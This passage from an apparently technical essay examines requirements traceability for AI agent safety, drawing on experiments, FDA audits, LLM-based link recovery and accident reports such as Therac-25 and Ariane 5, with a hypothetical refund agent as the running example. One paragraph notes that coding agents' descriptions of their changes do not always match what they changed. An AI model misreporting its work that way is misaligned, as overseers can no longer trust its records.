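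The tasks also suited the links. Participants received a description of the fault or desired change, then had to find the right place in the code and decide what to do there. A link from a requirement to its code directly helps with finding the place. The tasks did not include noticing that a requirement was missing. Participants wrote their solutions on paper, so they couldn't run tests, which might have exposed some of the wrong solutions in both conditions.

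Mäder and Egyed scored whether a solution made the requested change. They did not measure any safety outcome, such as whether a change to iTrust, which handles medical records, could hurt a patient.

All but two participants felt that the links had helped them, but some still found the links confusing and asked for comments explaining them. A trace matrix for an agent may need similar comments, because a cross linking a hazard to a control shows that somebody saw a connection but doesn't explain what it was.

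People have drawn conclusions that this experiment cannot support. *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, Antony's updated version of the itemis summary, ends by claiming that it takes a dedicated tool to turn traceability from overhead into an advantage. The experiment used a single tool and compared having links with having none. *ReqToCode* (2026), which proposes building requirement identities into a program's types so that links can't silently drift from the code, cites the experiment when arguing that stale links do active harm. That is plausible, but no group in the experiment worked with stale links. The proposal would not necessarily fix the refund agent's stale link, because the hazard was still called H1 after the limit changed.

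### Links and defects in open-source projects

Spending fifteen minutes on someone else's code is very different from working on a real product for years, so Patrick Rempel and Mäder turned to project records. In *Estimating the Implementation Risk of Requirements in Agile Software Development Projects* (2015), they used traceability metrics to look for signs that a requirement would be risky to implement. They then studied 24 medium to large open-source projects. Mäder summarises that study in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), the proceedings of a research meeting.

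Rempel and Mäder measured how completely the existing links in each component of each project supported a particular development activity. For example, if a payments component has ten requirements and seven of them link to code, its links would be 70 per cent complete, on a simple measure, for finding the code for a requirement. The same component might reach only 20 per cent for choosing which tests to repeat after a change, because that requires links to tests. The researchers then compared each component's completeness with its number of defects.

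Counts like these usually call for Poisson regression, a method for modelling how often something happens. A simple version for this kind of data would be:

log E[*D*ᵢⱼ] = log *s*ᵢⱼ + *a*ⱼ + *b* · *t*ᵢⱼ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the number of defects in component *i* of project *j*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the component's size, and *t*ᵢⱼ is the completeness of its links, from 0 to 1. *a*ⱼ stands for whatever makes project *j* more or less prone to defects. Going from no links to complete links multiplies the expected number of defects by *e*ᵇ. If *b* were −0.5, a fully linked component would have about 39 per cent fewer defects than an unlinked one of the same size in the same project.

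*The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) reports that traceability significantly affected the defect rate. It presents the experiment and the project study together as the first empirical evidence that traceability links improve both the speed and the quality of implementation. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the effect. It is not a measure of the effect's size, so a manager cannot infer from it whether complete links would prevent 5 or 50 per cent of defects.

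The bigger problem is that nobody assigned the links at random. As with aviation's safety record, careful engineers could account for both the good links and the low defect rate. Comparing components within one project controls for the project's rules and culture, but the developers still differ, and a conscientious one could produce both complete links and clean code.

Other distortions could hide a real benefit. Open-source defect records include only the defects that somebody reports, and a team that is careful about recording links may also be careful about recording bugs. Developers may also add links while fixing bugs, so a component could have many links because it had many defects.

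The experiment avoids all these problems because the experimenters decided which tasks came with links. People who had links made more correct changes, which may explain why links might reduce defects. The project study found the pattern outside the laboratory too. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that requirement-to-code links help people change code correctly, though the size of the benefit in real projects remains uncertain.

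Patterns in links may also be an early sign of defects. Nassar and Scandariato (2017), in *Traceability metrics as early predictors of software defects*, used data from one automotive application to study cross-cutting requirements, which several components implement, and overloaded components, which implement several requirements. They suspected that both patterns might precede defects. If they are right, a component can have both many links and more defects because its job is complicated. Any study that relates links to defects therefore has to distinguish having many links from having complete ones. One application is too few to show how well the two patterns predict defects in general.

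### People who check proposed links

The experiment assumed that the links were good. In practice, people create most links, and Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, notes that their mistakes often remain undetected. One possible solution is to have a program propose links by comparing the wording of the items, and have a person check them. *Humans in the traceability loop* (Hayes and Dekhtyar, 2005) pointed out that researchers had concentrated on the programs and knew little about how people made their decisions. An early trial with four analysts gave some reason to doubt that a better set of proposed links leads to a better final set.

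In *On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues (2011) asked 84 software engineering students at two American universities to link the requirements of a small Java code formatter to its system tests. The program had 32 requirements and 17 tests, giving 544 possible pairs, and the researchers had agreed that 23 of these were true links. Each student had about an hour to correct a draft matrix with a known number of errors. Thirty-eight students worked on paper, and 46 used one of two versions of a tracing tool.

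A matrix's precision is the share of its listed links that are correct, and its recall is the share of the correct links that it lists. The table shows the average change for each kind of draft, with 50 per cent as the boundary between low and high.

| Draft matrix | Students | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% → 64% | 31% → 65% |
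| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% → 53% | 72% → 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% → 61% | 29% → 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% → 73% | 72% → 64% |

The students greatly improved the worst drafts and made the best ones slightly worse. In the best group, the average loss of recall was one or two of the 23 true links. In *Towards Overcoming Human Analyst Fallibility in the Requirements Tracing Process*, Cuddeback, Dekhtyar and colleagues (2011) treat this as a reason to redesign the whole process, because a person's approval was supposed to guarantee the result.

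I̶t is less surprising that good drafts got worse than that the drafts made so little difference to recall.

The groups ended with an average recall between 53 and 65 per cent, and the accuracy of the draft they started with had no statistically significant effect on recall. The students seem to have largely replaced the draft with their own judgement, and on average they missed more than a third of the true links. None of them recovered the researchers' matrix, although every true link was found by at least one student. This suggests that several people working independently could find links that any one of them would miss, but someone would still have to separate those links from the false ones.

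Neither the students' confidence nor their experience with tracing or software engineering made a significant difference, though the range of experience was narrow because all of them were students. Unexpectedly, recall fell by an average of 24 percentage points among the fourteen who reported checking all or nearly all of the proposed links, because they rejected many true ones. The rest gained 5 points. This is weak evidence because it relies on fourteen people's descriptions of their own effort, but it is a reason not to assume that more checking gives better results.

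A professional with more time might well do better. The students received extra credit for taking part, whatever the quality of their work, and they all worked on the same small program. The researchers' matrix is also only a consensus. Niu, Wang and Gupta (2016), in *Gray Links in the Use of Requirements Traceability*, question whether a requirement has a single correct set of links. They assigned people to trace the same requirement for different purposes: verifying, changing or reusing it.

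For the refund agent, whether to link human approval (C5) to refunds to the wrong account (H2) could depend on what the link is for. An engineer redesigning the approval screen would want the link, because the employee might spot a strange account number. An assessor counting reliable barriers against H2 would probably leave it out. Both choices are reasonable, so a matrix for an agent should define what a cross means before anyone checks the crosses.

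### From requirement links to hazard links

Dekhtyar and colleagues studied links between requirements and tests, which are close to the last part of an agent's chain, where a control meets its test. Their way of scoring a matrix fits hazards less well. They combined precision *P* and recall *R* into a single score:

F₂ = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

This score gives recall more weight than precision. A matrix with 50 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall scores 0.78, while one with 90 per cent precision and 50 per cent recall scores 0.55. This weighting suits an engineer who wants to see everything a change might affect and can ignore a few irrelevant results.

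For hazards, a false link can be more dangerous than a missing one because it makes an uncovered hazard look covered, as the cross under human approval did for duplicate refunds. A missing link makes the hazard look uncovered, so somebody investigates, although a team may also delete a useful control because it looks like an orphan. Precision therefore deserves at least as much weight as recall, and even the students with the best drafts handed in matrices in which about a quarter of the links were wrong.

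The benefit that Mäder and Egyed found should carry over best to changes. An engineer lowering the refund limit could follow the links from H1 to the cap, the approval step and the test V1, and would be less likely to leave one of them at the old value. With six controls, she could also read them all. The links would help more in a company with dozens of agents and hundreds of controls, particularly once the people who wrote the controls have left.

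In the experiment, clicking a link took the participant to a few highlighted lines of code. It is less clear what a link to a neural guardrail should open. Borg, Englund and Durán, in Antoniol and colleagues' volume, consider the same problem for self-driving cars and suggest three places where a trace from a safety requirement could end: a "safety cage" around the neural network, a model of the network that people can interpret, or the examples used to train and test it. The amount cap is a safety cage. A link to the injection classifier would be more useful if it opened the malicious and harmless emails in the test set, so that readers could see which attacks were missing.

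None of these results shows that a trace matrix helps people find an uncovered hazard or an unnecessary control. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test that. Researchers could take an agent with a known set of hazards, remove one control, add another that serves no purpose, and ask reviewers to find the uncovered hazard and the unnecessary control. Some reviewers would get only the list of controls, some a correct matrix, and some a matrix that wrongly marks the uncovered hazard as covered. The last group matters most, because if it missed the hazard more often than reviewers with no matrix, a badly kept matrix would be worse than none. Researchers could also give the same materials to coding agents. These can search code much faster than people, so they may gain less from links that only save time, but they may also have nobody to ask why a control exists.

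## Audits and interviews on cost and upkeep

Mäder and Egyed gave the participants in their experiments trace links, but companies have to create the links themselves and keep them correct. Audits of regulated software suggest that many companies do this badly, even when a regulator will read the result.

### Ten submissions to the FDA

In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013) evaluated the traceability information in ten submissions that manufacturers prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems that made it harder for the agency's reviewers to judge a product's safety in reasonable time and reduced their confidence in the product, which traceability links are supposed to increase.

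All the manufacturers had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but according to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. Some lacked a whole path, with no links between two kinds of item. Others had gaps within a path, redundant links, or links at the wrong level of detail, and reviewers struggled to work out why individual links were there.

The last two faults are less obvious than a gap, but a developer could easily make them with the refund agent. Suppose the matrix links H1 (a refund above the limit) to the amount cap and the cap to test V1, but also links H1 directly to V1. The direct link is redundant, and it may still point to the old test if an engineer later replaces the cap and its test. A link at the wrong level of detail might connect H4 (hidden instructions) to the whole system prompt, when only one sentence of the prompt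 concerns H4.

Ten submissions are too few to estimate how common such faults are among medical devices, and the review predates the FDA's current guidance. The review also assessed the paperwork, so it doesn't show whether any of the ten devices was unsafe.

### Comparing projects with their guidelines

Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2014) developed a more systematic audit in *Mind the Gap*, which Rempel summarises in Cleland-Huang and colleagues' seminar report. Their method parses a guideline into a model of the kinds of item it mentions and the links it requires between them. It then compares this model with a project's actual links and flags missing paths, redundant or inconsistent data, and other problems.

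Such a comparison has two steps. Let *G* be the set of pairs of item types that the guideline requires to be linked, and *P* the set of pairs for which the project has at least one link. The auditor first finds the missing paths, *G* \ *P*, which are the pairs in *G* that are not in *P*. Then, for each pair in both sets, the auditor looks for individual items without a link. If a guideline required links from hazards to controls and from controls to tests, the refund agent would have no missing paths, but the second step would find one hazard without a control and three controls without tests. A risk register with no column for tests would fail the first step.

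Rempel and his co-authors applied the method to seven safety-critical projects from four industries, using one guideline for each industry: ISO 26262-6 for cars, DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C) for aircraft, the FDA's submission guide for medical devices, and ECSS-E-40 for space software. None of the projects fully conformed to its guideline.

"Fully" is a demanding standard, since a single missing link fails it. It is more worrying that the problems resembled those in the FDA submissions, which included missing paths. The firms may have been careless about links that matter, or the guidelines may require many links that nobody needs. To find out which, an auditor would have to check whether the missing links concealed unaddressed hazards.

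### Why firms leave links out

In her talk in the seminar report, Cleland-Huang puts much of the blame on the guidelines. She argues that certifiers ask for links between almost every pair of item types and give only weak reasons for each. A full trace for an agent has six kinds of item, from loss to test result. Connecting them in a chain takes five sets of links, while linking every kind to every other would take fifteen.

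Manufacturers who don't see the point of all the links the guideline prescribes deliver only some of them. Certifiers tend to accept this, so manufacturers learn that they can deliver less. Practitioners told Cleland-Huang that they often add traceability as an afterthought, mainly for compliance, and rarely use the links to answer their own questions. The benefits in Mäder and Egyed's experiments came while people were changing software, so a firm that adds its links just before a submission pays for them after missing most of the chances to use them.

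Cleland-Huang would concentrate tracing on hazards, safety claims and evidence, and would make links a by-product of ordinary work, for example by having developers tag each work request with the code they changed for it. The narrower focus fits agents well, but it might leave out the links from requirements to code, which have the best experimental evidence behind them, so the developers' tags would have to supply those links.

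Other speakers at the seminar gave more ordinary reasons. Regan, who works with Irish medical-device companies, listed cost, the difficulty of calculating a return on investment, and a lack of guidance. Many of these companies are very small, and the standards they must follow have different traceability requirements, so they are unsure what to trace.

Toom described Gene-Auto, a project that ran mainly from 2006 to 2008 and built a prototype tool that generates code for safety-critical systems. Its developers chose not to explicitly trace source code and test cases to requirements, because the requirements were still changing with every iteration and the design was clear enough that they saw little risk of the software departing from the requirements. An agent developer who rewrites the system prompt every week could reasonably make the same argument, at least until the agent has real customers.

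Some of the links take less work to maintain in QGen, Gene-Auto's successor. Its developers write low-level requirements as annotations in the source files, beside the functions they describe. Anyone who changes a function sees its requirement, and it is easy to check that every public function has one.

A further obstacle is that the people who do the work of recording links are often not the ones who use them. Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*, reviewed 67 articles and interviewed ten practitioners about links from requirements back to their origins. According to the articles, people often consider the effort too high for the expected benefit. In the interviews, consultants were more aware of the benefits than people who worked inside a project. Krause and her co-authors suggest this is partly because firms call consultants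 in when something has already gone wrong, and the consultants then have to trace requirements to understand the project. Seven of the ten interviewees were consultants, so the comparison relies on only three other people. The difference is plausible, though, because an engineer who writes down a reason already knows it, and her successor is the one who benefits.

### A company that works without the links

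*When Traceability Goes Awry* (Fucci, Alégroth and Axelsson, 2022) describes a research project that failed because the links it needed between requirements and tests did not exist. In 2019 the researchers began working with a large telecommunications company whose testing organisation suspected that its efforts were not producing the quality they should. They wanted to find out which requirements caused the most trouble and whether those requirements had weak tests, so they had to know which tests belonged to which requirement.

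The company had no direct links between requirements and tests, so the researchers tried to connect them through issue reports, which describe defects and were already linked to requirements. If each report named the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed the defect, they could follow the commit to the relevant tests, but only about 10 per cent of the reports did. They then searched several years of commit messages for issue numbers and again found few. When they read 50 random messages, they saw that automatic tools had filled in most of the template, or that developers had used it for code clean-ups unrelated to the reports. The team could not rebuild the links, even though one researcher spent about 20 hours a month at the company's offices in early 2020.

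The company's specifications, requirements and code were in separate systems that could not be connected without extra work, although nobody had decided against traceability. The company kept specifications in a system it had built itself, to protect trade secrets and prevent data loss. It tracked requirements in a commercial product that had reached the end of its life, and it kept code in open-source tools. Different parts of the organisation ran these systems.

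Yet thousands of developers were producing millions of lines of code, on time and to their customers' satisfaction. Fucci and colleagues conclude that academics may have overstated the need for traceability and question its return on investment in large projects. They advise companies to trace selectively and prioritize links between requirements and tests.

The case is a useful corrective to the literature, but it is weaker evidence against links than it first appears. The testers suspected a quality problem, and nobody could find out whether they were right because the links were missing. A company can also notice dissatisfied customers without a trace matrix, but it is much less likely to notice a safeguard that has never had to work, such as a check against an attack that nobody has tried yet.

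Fucci and colleagues did not measure what it would have cost to maintain the links. This is the main gap in the evidence, which is much stronger on whether people find tracing expensive than on how much it costs.

### How links decay

Some links take only a few seconds to make. For example, many open-source projects ask developers to start each commit message with an issue number. Rath, Rendall and colleagues (2018), in *Traceability in the Wild*, counted how often developers in six projects did so. The projects averaged about 60 per cent of commits with a link, but about 48 per cent of all commits had none, because some of the projects with the most commits linked the smallest share of them.

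In Pig, a programming language for data analysis, about 4 per cent of commits lacked a link, compared with 76 per cent in the build tool Maven. Some of these commits may have had no issue to link to. Others had a link that no program could follow, as when a developer working on the language Groovy mistyped an issue's ID as "GROVY-5082". If people often skip a link that takes seconds, they will probably skip links to hazards more often, because those take some thought. But Pig's record suggests that a team can get nearly everyone to follow a simple rule.

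Links also go stale. Rahimi, another speaker at the seminar, said this happens especially often with links between code and requirements, because developers frequently reorganise code without updating the links. The "suspect" flags in tracing tools are meant to catch stale links, but a person has to clear each flag.

A hypothetical example shows why these flags pile up. Suppose a company has 500 links for its agents, and each end of a link has a 10 per cent chance of changing in a given month, independently of the other. In the first month, 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the links, or 95, become suspect. If one in twenty of those is really stale, someone has to read about 90 correct links to find 5 stale ones, which takes about eight hours at five minutes per link. If nobody does this for three months, the suspect share rises to 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47 per cent, and engineers have little reason to take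 any of the flags seriously.

Agents can make upkeep harder. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, every link that relies on a test of the model's behaviour becomes suspect at once. Reading the links can't show whether they still hold, so the developer has to run the tests again. This is fairly cheap if the tests are automatic but expensive if they need people, as a proper test of human approval does.

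*Leveraging Traceability to Integrate Safety Analysis Artifacts into the Software Development Process* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2023) tries to make the flags more informative. In its example, rescue drones must stay out of restricted airspace, and one safety requirement is that a drone flying autonomously must fetch data on that airspace. The original design met this requirement by checking continuously during flight. To save resources, the developers changed the design to check once each time the drone plans a new path.

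The new design arguably still meets the requirement, but it makes the drone more likely to fly on outdated airspace data, which the requirement exists to prevent. In the proposed system, a tool compares the two versions and highlights the change. Warnings then spread along the links to the hazard analysis and the safety case. The developer has to record the alternatives and the reasons for the change, and a safety analyst decides whether the hazard is still under control.

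This is a worked example, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did not measure whether analysts make better decisions with the tool. It shows every change, and they list separating harmless changes from dangerous ones as an open problem. A recorded reason should make each flag quicker to judge, but it won't reduce the number of flags. The problem they address is real, since safety experts in a study they cite reported that safety cases had "no effective mechanisms for managing change".

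Some stale links can be avoided by storing each fact only once. If the hazard description, the cap and the test all read the refund limit from one stored value, a manager who lowered it to 300 dollars would change all three at once. This wouldn't work for a hazard such as "the agent shows one customer's data to another", which can only be recorded as a sentence that someone has to interpret.

### Recovering links with language models

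Perhaps companies could stop maintaining links and have a program reconstruct them when needed. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, and language models have made the programs considerably better at finding links but have done less to reduce the work of checking the results.

Rath and colleagues trained an earlier kind of program to suggest missing issue numbers. When a developer chose from its suggestions, they included the right ones 96 per cent of the time, but only a third of the suggestions were right. When the program added links automatically, at least 89 per cent were right in every project, but it found only half of the missing links. Newer results show the same trade-off between finding more links and getting fewer wrong.

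Many recent systems first retrieve the code files whose text most resembles a requirement, then ask a language model whether each file implements it. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) compares one such system, which used GPT-4o, with older methods on two projects. On the tourism application eTour, the system found 73 per cent of the true links, and 41 per cent of the links it proposed were right. On the medical-records program iTrust, the figures were 45 and 20 per cent. The simplest keyword method was right more often on eTour, at 56 per cent, but it found only 43 per cent of the true links there and 23 per cent on iTrust.

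Later steps cannot recover a file that the first step misses. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) removed that step by giving GPT-5 the whole codebase with each requirement and instructing it to prefer a false link to a missed one. In another version, one copy of the model argued for links, a second argued against them, and a third decided. They tested both versions on eTour, iTrust and the drone-control system Dronology, which together have 987 true links among 46,822 possible pairs.

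| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Proposed links to check | True links found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve 20 files, then classify them | 43.6% | 42.3% | 961 | 401 |
| Read the whole codebase | 17.8% | 80.9% | 4,759 | 788 |
| Debate with a judge | 24.5% | 71.0% | 3,062 | 682 |

Reading the whole codebase nearly doubled the number of true links found but required five times as much checking. If a person needs one minute per proposed link, checking 4,759 links takes about 79 hours. That is a tenth of the time needed to check every possible pair, but the team would still need about 1,350 maintenance tasks to recover those hours if each task saved as much time as Mäder and Egyed measured.

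The computing cost may matter too, since the model rereads the entire codebase for every requirement. *R2Code* (2026) tries to reduce this cost by giving the model a small selection of evidence and varying how much it retrieves. The cost is negligible for something as small as the refund agent.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better. But these benchmarks have been public for years, so the models may have seen the answers in training. Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026), in *TraceLLM*, criticise an earlier study for a similar problem, because its researchers reported results on data they had used to design their prompts.

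Some of the errors are also debatable. For one eTour feature, the benchmark's list includes IDBVisitBC, an interface that declares functions for handling feedback. The list omits DBVisitBC, so Banerjee and colleagues had to count it as a false link, although its name suggests that it implements that interface. An engineer changing the feature would probably want to see both files.

The wording of the documents also affects the results. Hey and Frattini found that programs did worse when one function was described across several requirements. Requirements that included implementation details seemed slightly easier to trace, which conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's advice to keep solutions out of safety requirements. A developer shouldn't write worse requirements to help a program, especially for such a small gain.

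*TraceLLM* recommends that human analysts review the proposed links, but reviewers may remove true links as well as false ones. In an experiment by Dekhtyar and colleagues, students did this when they started with a draft of low precision and high recall, which is the kind of draft the whole-codebase method produces. Professionals might do better, but a team that pays for high recall could lose some of it during the review.

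### What recovered links can't tell an agent developer

False links matter most in a search for uncovered hazards, because a single one can hide a gap. On iTrust, the whole-codebase method proposed 1,874 false links for 131 requirements, an average of 14 each. If it performed similarly on a list of hazards and controls, almost every hazard would appear to have a control until someone removed the false links. A developer looking for gaps should tell the model to propose only high-confidence links, even if it misses some real ones.

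Orphaned controls are even harder to trace. *ReqToCode* observes that every recovery method works after the fact. A model could easily match the refund agent's banned-word list with the hazard that the agent insults a customer, but this plausible explanation may never have been anyone's reason for the list. A capable model will nearly always suggest a purpose for a control when asked. A recovered link should therefore carry a label that distinguishes it from one that the control's author recorded.

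*Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) reports "phantom" links, in which models linked documentation to code mentioned in the text but missing from the files they were given. A program can detect these errors by checking whether the file exists. They could be useful when tracing an agent's guardrails, because a phantom link might reveal that the documentation describes a guardrail nobody built.

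AI also causes some of the missing links. Banerjee and colleagues note that AI-generated code typically comes without links to the requirements or prompts behind it, and that the descriptions coding agents write for their changes don't always match what they changed. It would be easy to instruct a coding agent to record the hazard whenever it adds a control. Recording it then probably takes the least work, because the reason is often in the request the agent has just received. But because agents' descriptions can be inaccurate, someone would have to check a sample of the records against the code.

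### Whether tracing removes clutter or adds to it

Rae and colleagues (2018) use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make operations safer. It can come from duplication, from applying a useful measure where it doesn't help, or from rules more detailed than safety requires.

Agents seem likely to accumulate guardrails. After an embarrassing reply, someone takes a minute to add a sentence to the system prompt or a word to the banned list. Removing that safeguard later is riskier for the person who does it, because nobody keeps count of the harmless replies it blocked, but everyone will know who deleted it if the embarrassing reply happens again.

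A trace matrix can help with part of this. The backward query finds the banned-word list, and a reviewer who sees five controls for one hazard can ask whether all five are necessary, although some may be deliberate layers. The matrix is less useful when a measure has been copied to the wrong place. Suppose the shop copies human approval from the refund agent to an agent that can only look up delivery dates, along with the link to "refund above the limit". Because the copied approval step is linked to a hazard, it will never appear as an orphan, even though the second agent cannot pay anyone. To spot the mistake, someone has to check whether the hazard can occur in that agent.

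Tracing can also make unnecessary controls harder to remove. If a company requires every control to have a hazard, an engineer with an unexplained word list can invent a hazard to satisfy the rule. Anyone who later wants to delete the list must argue against a documented hazard, which is harder than arguing against a list that nobody can explain. NASA's approach, in which the team discusses whether each orphan is necessary, is therefore better than a rule that forbids orphans.

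The record can itself become clutter. Cleland-Huang describes firms adding links late and rarely consulting them, which comes close to Rae's definition of clutter. The audits looked for faults in the links but did not count how many needless controls anyone removed because of the links, so they can't show whether the links add more clutter than they help remove.

A company could check whether the matrix is worth maintaining by recording, over a few months, each time it led someone to add, repair, test or remove a control, and comparing that with the hours spent on upkeep. For the refund agent, an afternoon spent on five hazards would be worthwhile if it prevented a few duplicate refunds. Eight hours a month spent on 500 links that no engineer opens would be wasted, even if every link were correct.

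## Accident and incident reports

The auditors of FDA submissions could count missing links, but they could not tell whether any had led to patient harm. Accident investigators start from the harm and look for the step that failed. In each of the five accidents below, the chain from hazard to test broke at a different place. For each, the question is whether a reviewer with a trace matrix would have noticed the break in time.

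### Therac-25: the interlocks went and the hazard stayed

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software. The standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), which they put together from public documents.

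The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. The hazard was the strong beam reaching a patient with no target in the way. In two of the accidents, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected the entry to electrons. The software registered only part of the correction, so it moved the target away and left the beam at full strength. One patient who should have received 180 rads probably received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second.

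On the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, software only made the machine more convenient to operate. Computing Cases' *System Safety* describes how AECL removed many of the hardware interlocks for the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20 turned out to contain the same software fault as the Therac-25, but its interlocks had stopped the beam. AECL had treated the older machine's good record as evidence of safe software rather than of effective interlocks.

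A record linking the overdose hazard to each interlock would have shown a gap as soon as AECL removed the interlocks. An engineer could have closed the gap on paper by putting a cross under "software", and AECL's safety analysis did something close to that. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a set of university course notes, the first analysis left out software, even though software had nearly all the responsibility for safety. Leveson and Turner found that the analysis did include the event "computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and no justification. A query for hazards without a tested control would have been more useful here, because it would have prompted someone to ask how AECL had tested the software against this hazard.

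In 1987 AECL added a hardware circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse if it detects an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson and Turner call this an independent safety mechanism. In *The Therac-25*, her thirty-year retrospective, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so they can lose this independence. The refund agent's developers would repeat AECL's mistake if they removed the amount cap because they had never noticed a new model trying to exceed it, since the cap itself may have kept them from noticing.

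### Mars Polar Lander: a sentence that never reached the programmers

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the cause is only probable. However, a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, had little doubt that the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground (*Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander*, 2000). The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

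Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and the jolt made the sensors briefly signal a landing. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produces two such readings. If the timing is random, a signal of *t* milliseconds, with *t* between 10 and 20, produces them with probability (*t* − 10)/10, or one in five for a 12-millisecond signal. In two tests on a sister lander, unfolding the legs produced signals of between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds, and both tests would have led to an engine shutdown. The software stored the false touchdown and acted on it at 40 metres, the height at which it was first allowed to stop the engines. Programmers fixed the fault for the next lander with one line of code that clears the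 stored value.

Systems engineers had anticipated bad sensor signals and required the software not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure they later changed to 40. Whoever turned the system requirements into software requirements left this restriction out. Testers checked the software against the software requirements, so they never tested the restriction.

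An ordinary trace matrix could have missed the lost sentence. It was the last of three in a single numbered requirement, and the first, about reading the sensors 100 times a second, did reach the software document. A matrix with one row per numbered requirement would therefore have shown a link and no gap. The reviewers would have needed a row for each sentence to see the omission.

The engineers also left out the sentence's purpose, which was to protect against failed sensors and false signals. A programmer who did read it might have waited until 40 metres to act on the data and still kept the stored value. If the sentence had been linked to the hazard, "the engines stop too early because unfolding the legs jolts the sensors", the programmer would have known what to guard against.

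The project missed other chances to catch the problem. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals, and two weeks later the programmers reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but a drawing error had led to faulty wiring, so the software received nothing from the sensors. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but nobody unfolded the legs again. Testers also simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it. Listing that test beside "false touchdown signal" in a matrix could have made the hazard look tested, although the signal that probably destroyed the lander was brief.

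### Ariane 5: a function that outlived its purpose

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the failure to software reused from Ariane 4. The software included a function that aligns the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Alignment is useful only before launch, but on Ariane 4 engineers let it run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons".

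Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as its predecessor. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value a 16-bit signed integer can hold. The backup unit's computer shut down, and the active unit's followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

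Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of this variable on Ariane 4. The project partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and nobody tested the unit against it.

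A search for orphans would not have found the alignment function, because it had a parent requirement inherited from Ariane 4. It was not dead code either, since it ran on every flight. A reviewer would have had to trace the requirement back to its reason, interrupted countdowns, and ask whether that reason still applied. Gotel and Finkelstein's practitioners had the most trouble with these links between requirements and the reasons for them.

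The order to shut down on any error was itself a control. It was designed for random hardware failures, where switching to a backup makes sense. It could not help with a design error, because both units ran the same software. A developer who has two copies of one model check each other's work takes the same risk, even though a matrix tracing guardrails to hazards would show two controls.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board praised the programme's "completeness and traceability of documents" in its foreword, but criticised the unit's specification for omitting the trajectory and the limits within which the software would work. It recommended that outsiders join the reviews and that reviewers assess the substance of the arguments instead of checking that the verifications had been done. It also wanted justifications to get as much attention as code, because the reasoning behind the three unprotected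 variables had been practically invisible to outside reviewers.

### Knight Capital: a list of controls that began with the controls

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unintended trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

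In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag, but a technician did not install it on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg without a working counter and made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

Knight's system had sent staff 97 automated emails that morning containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

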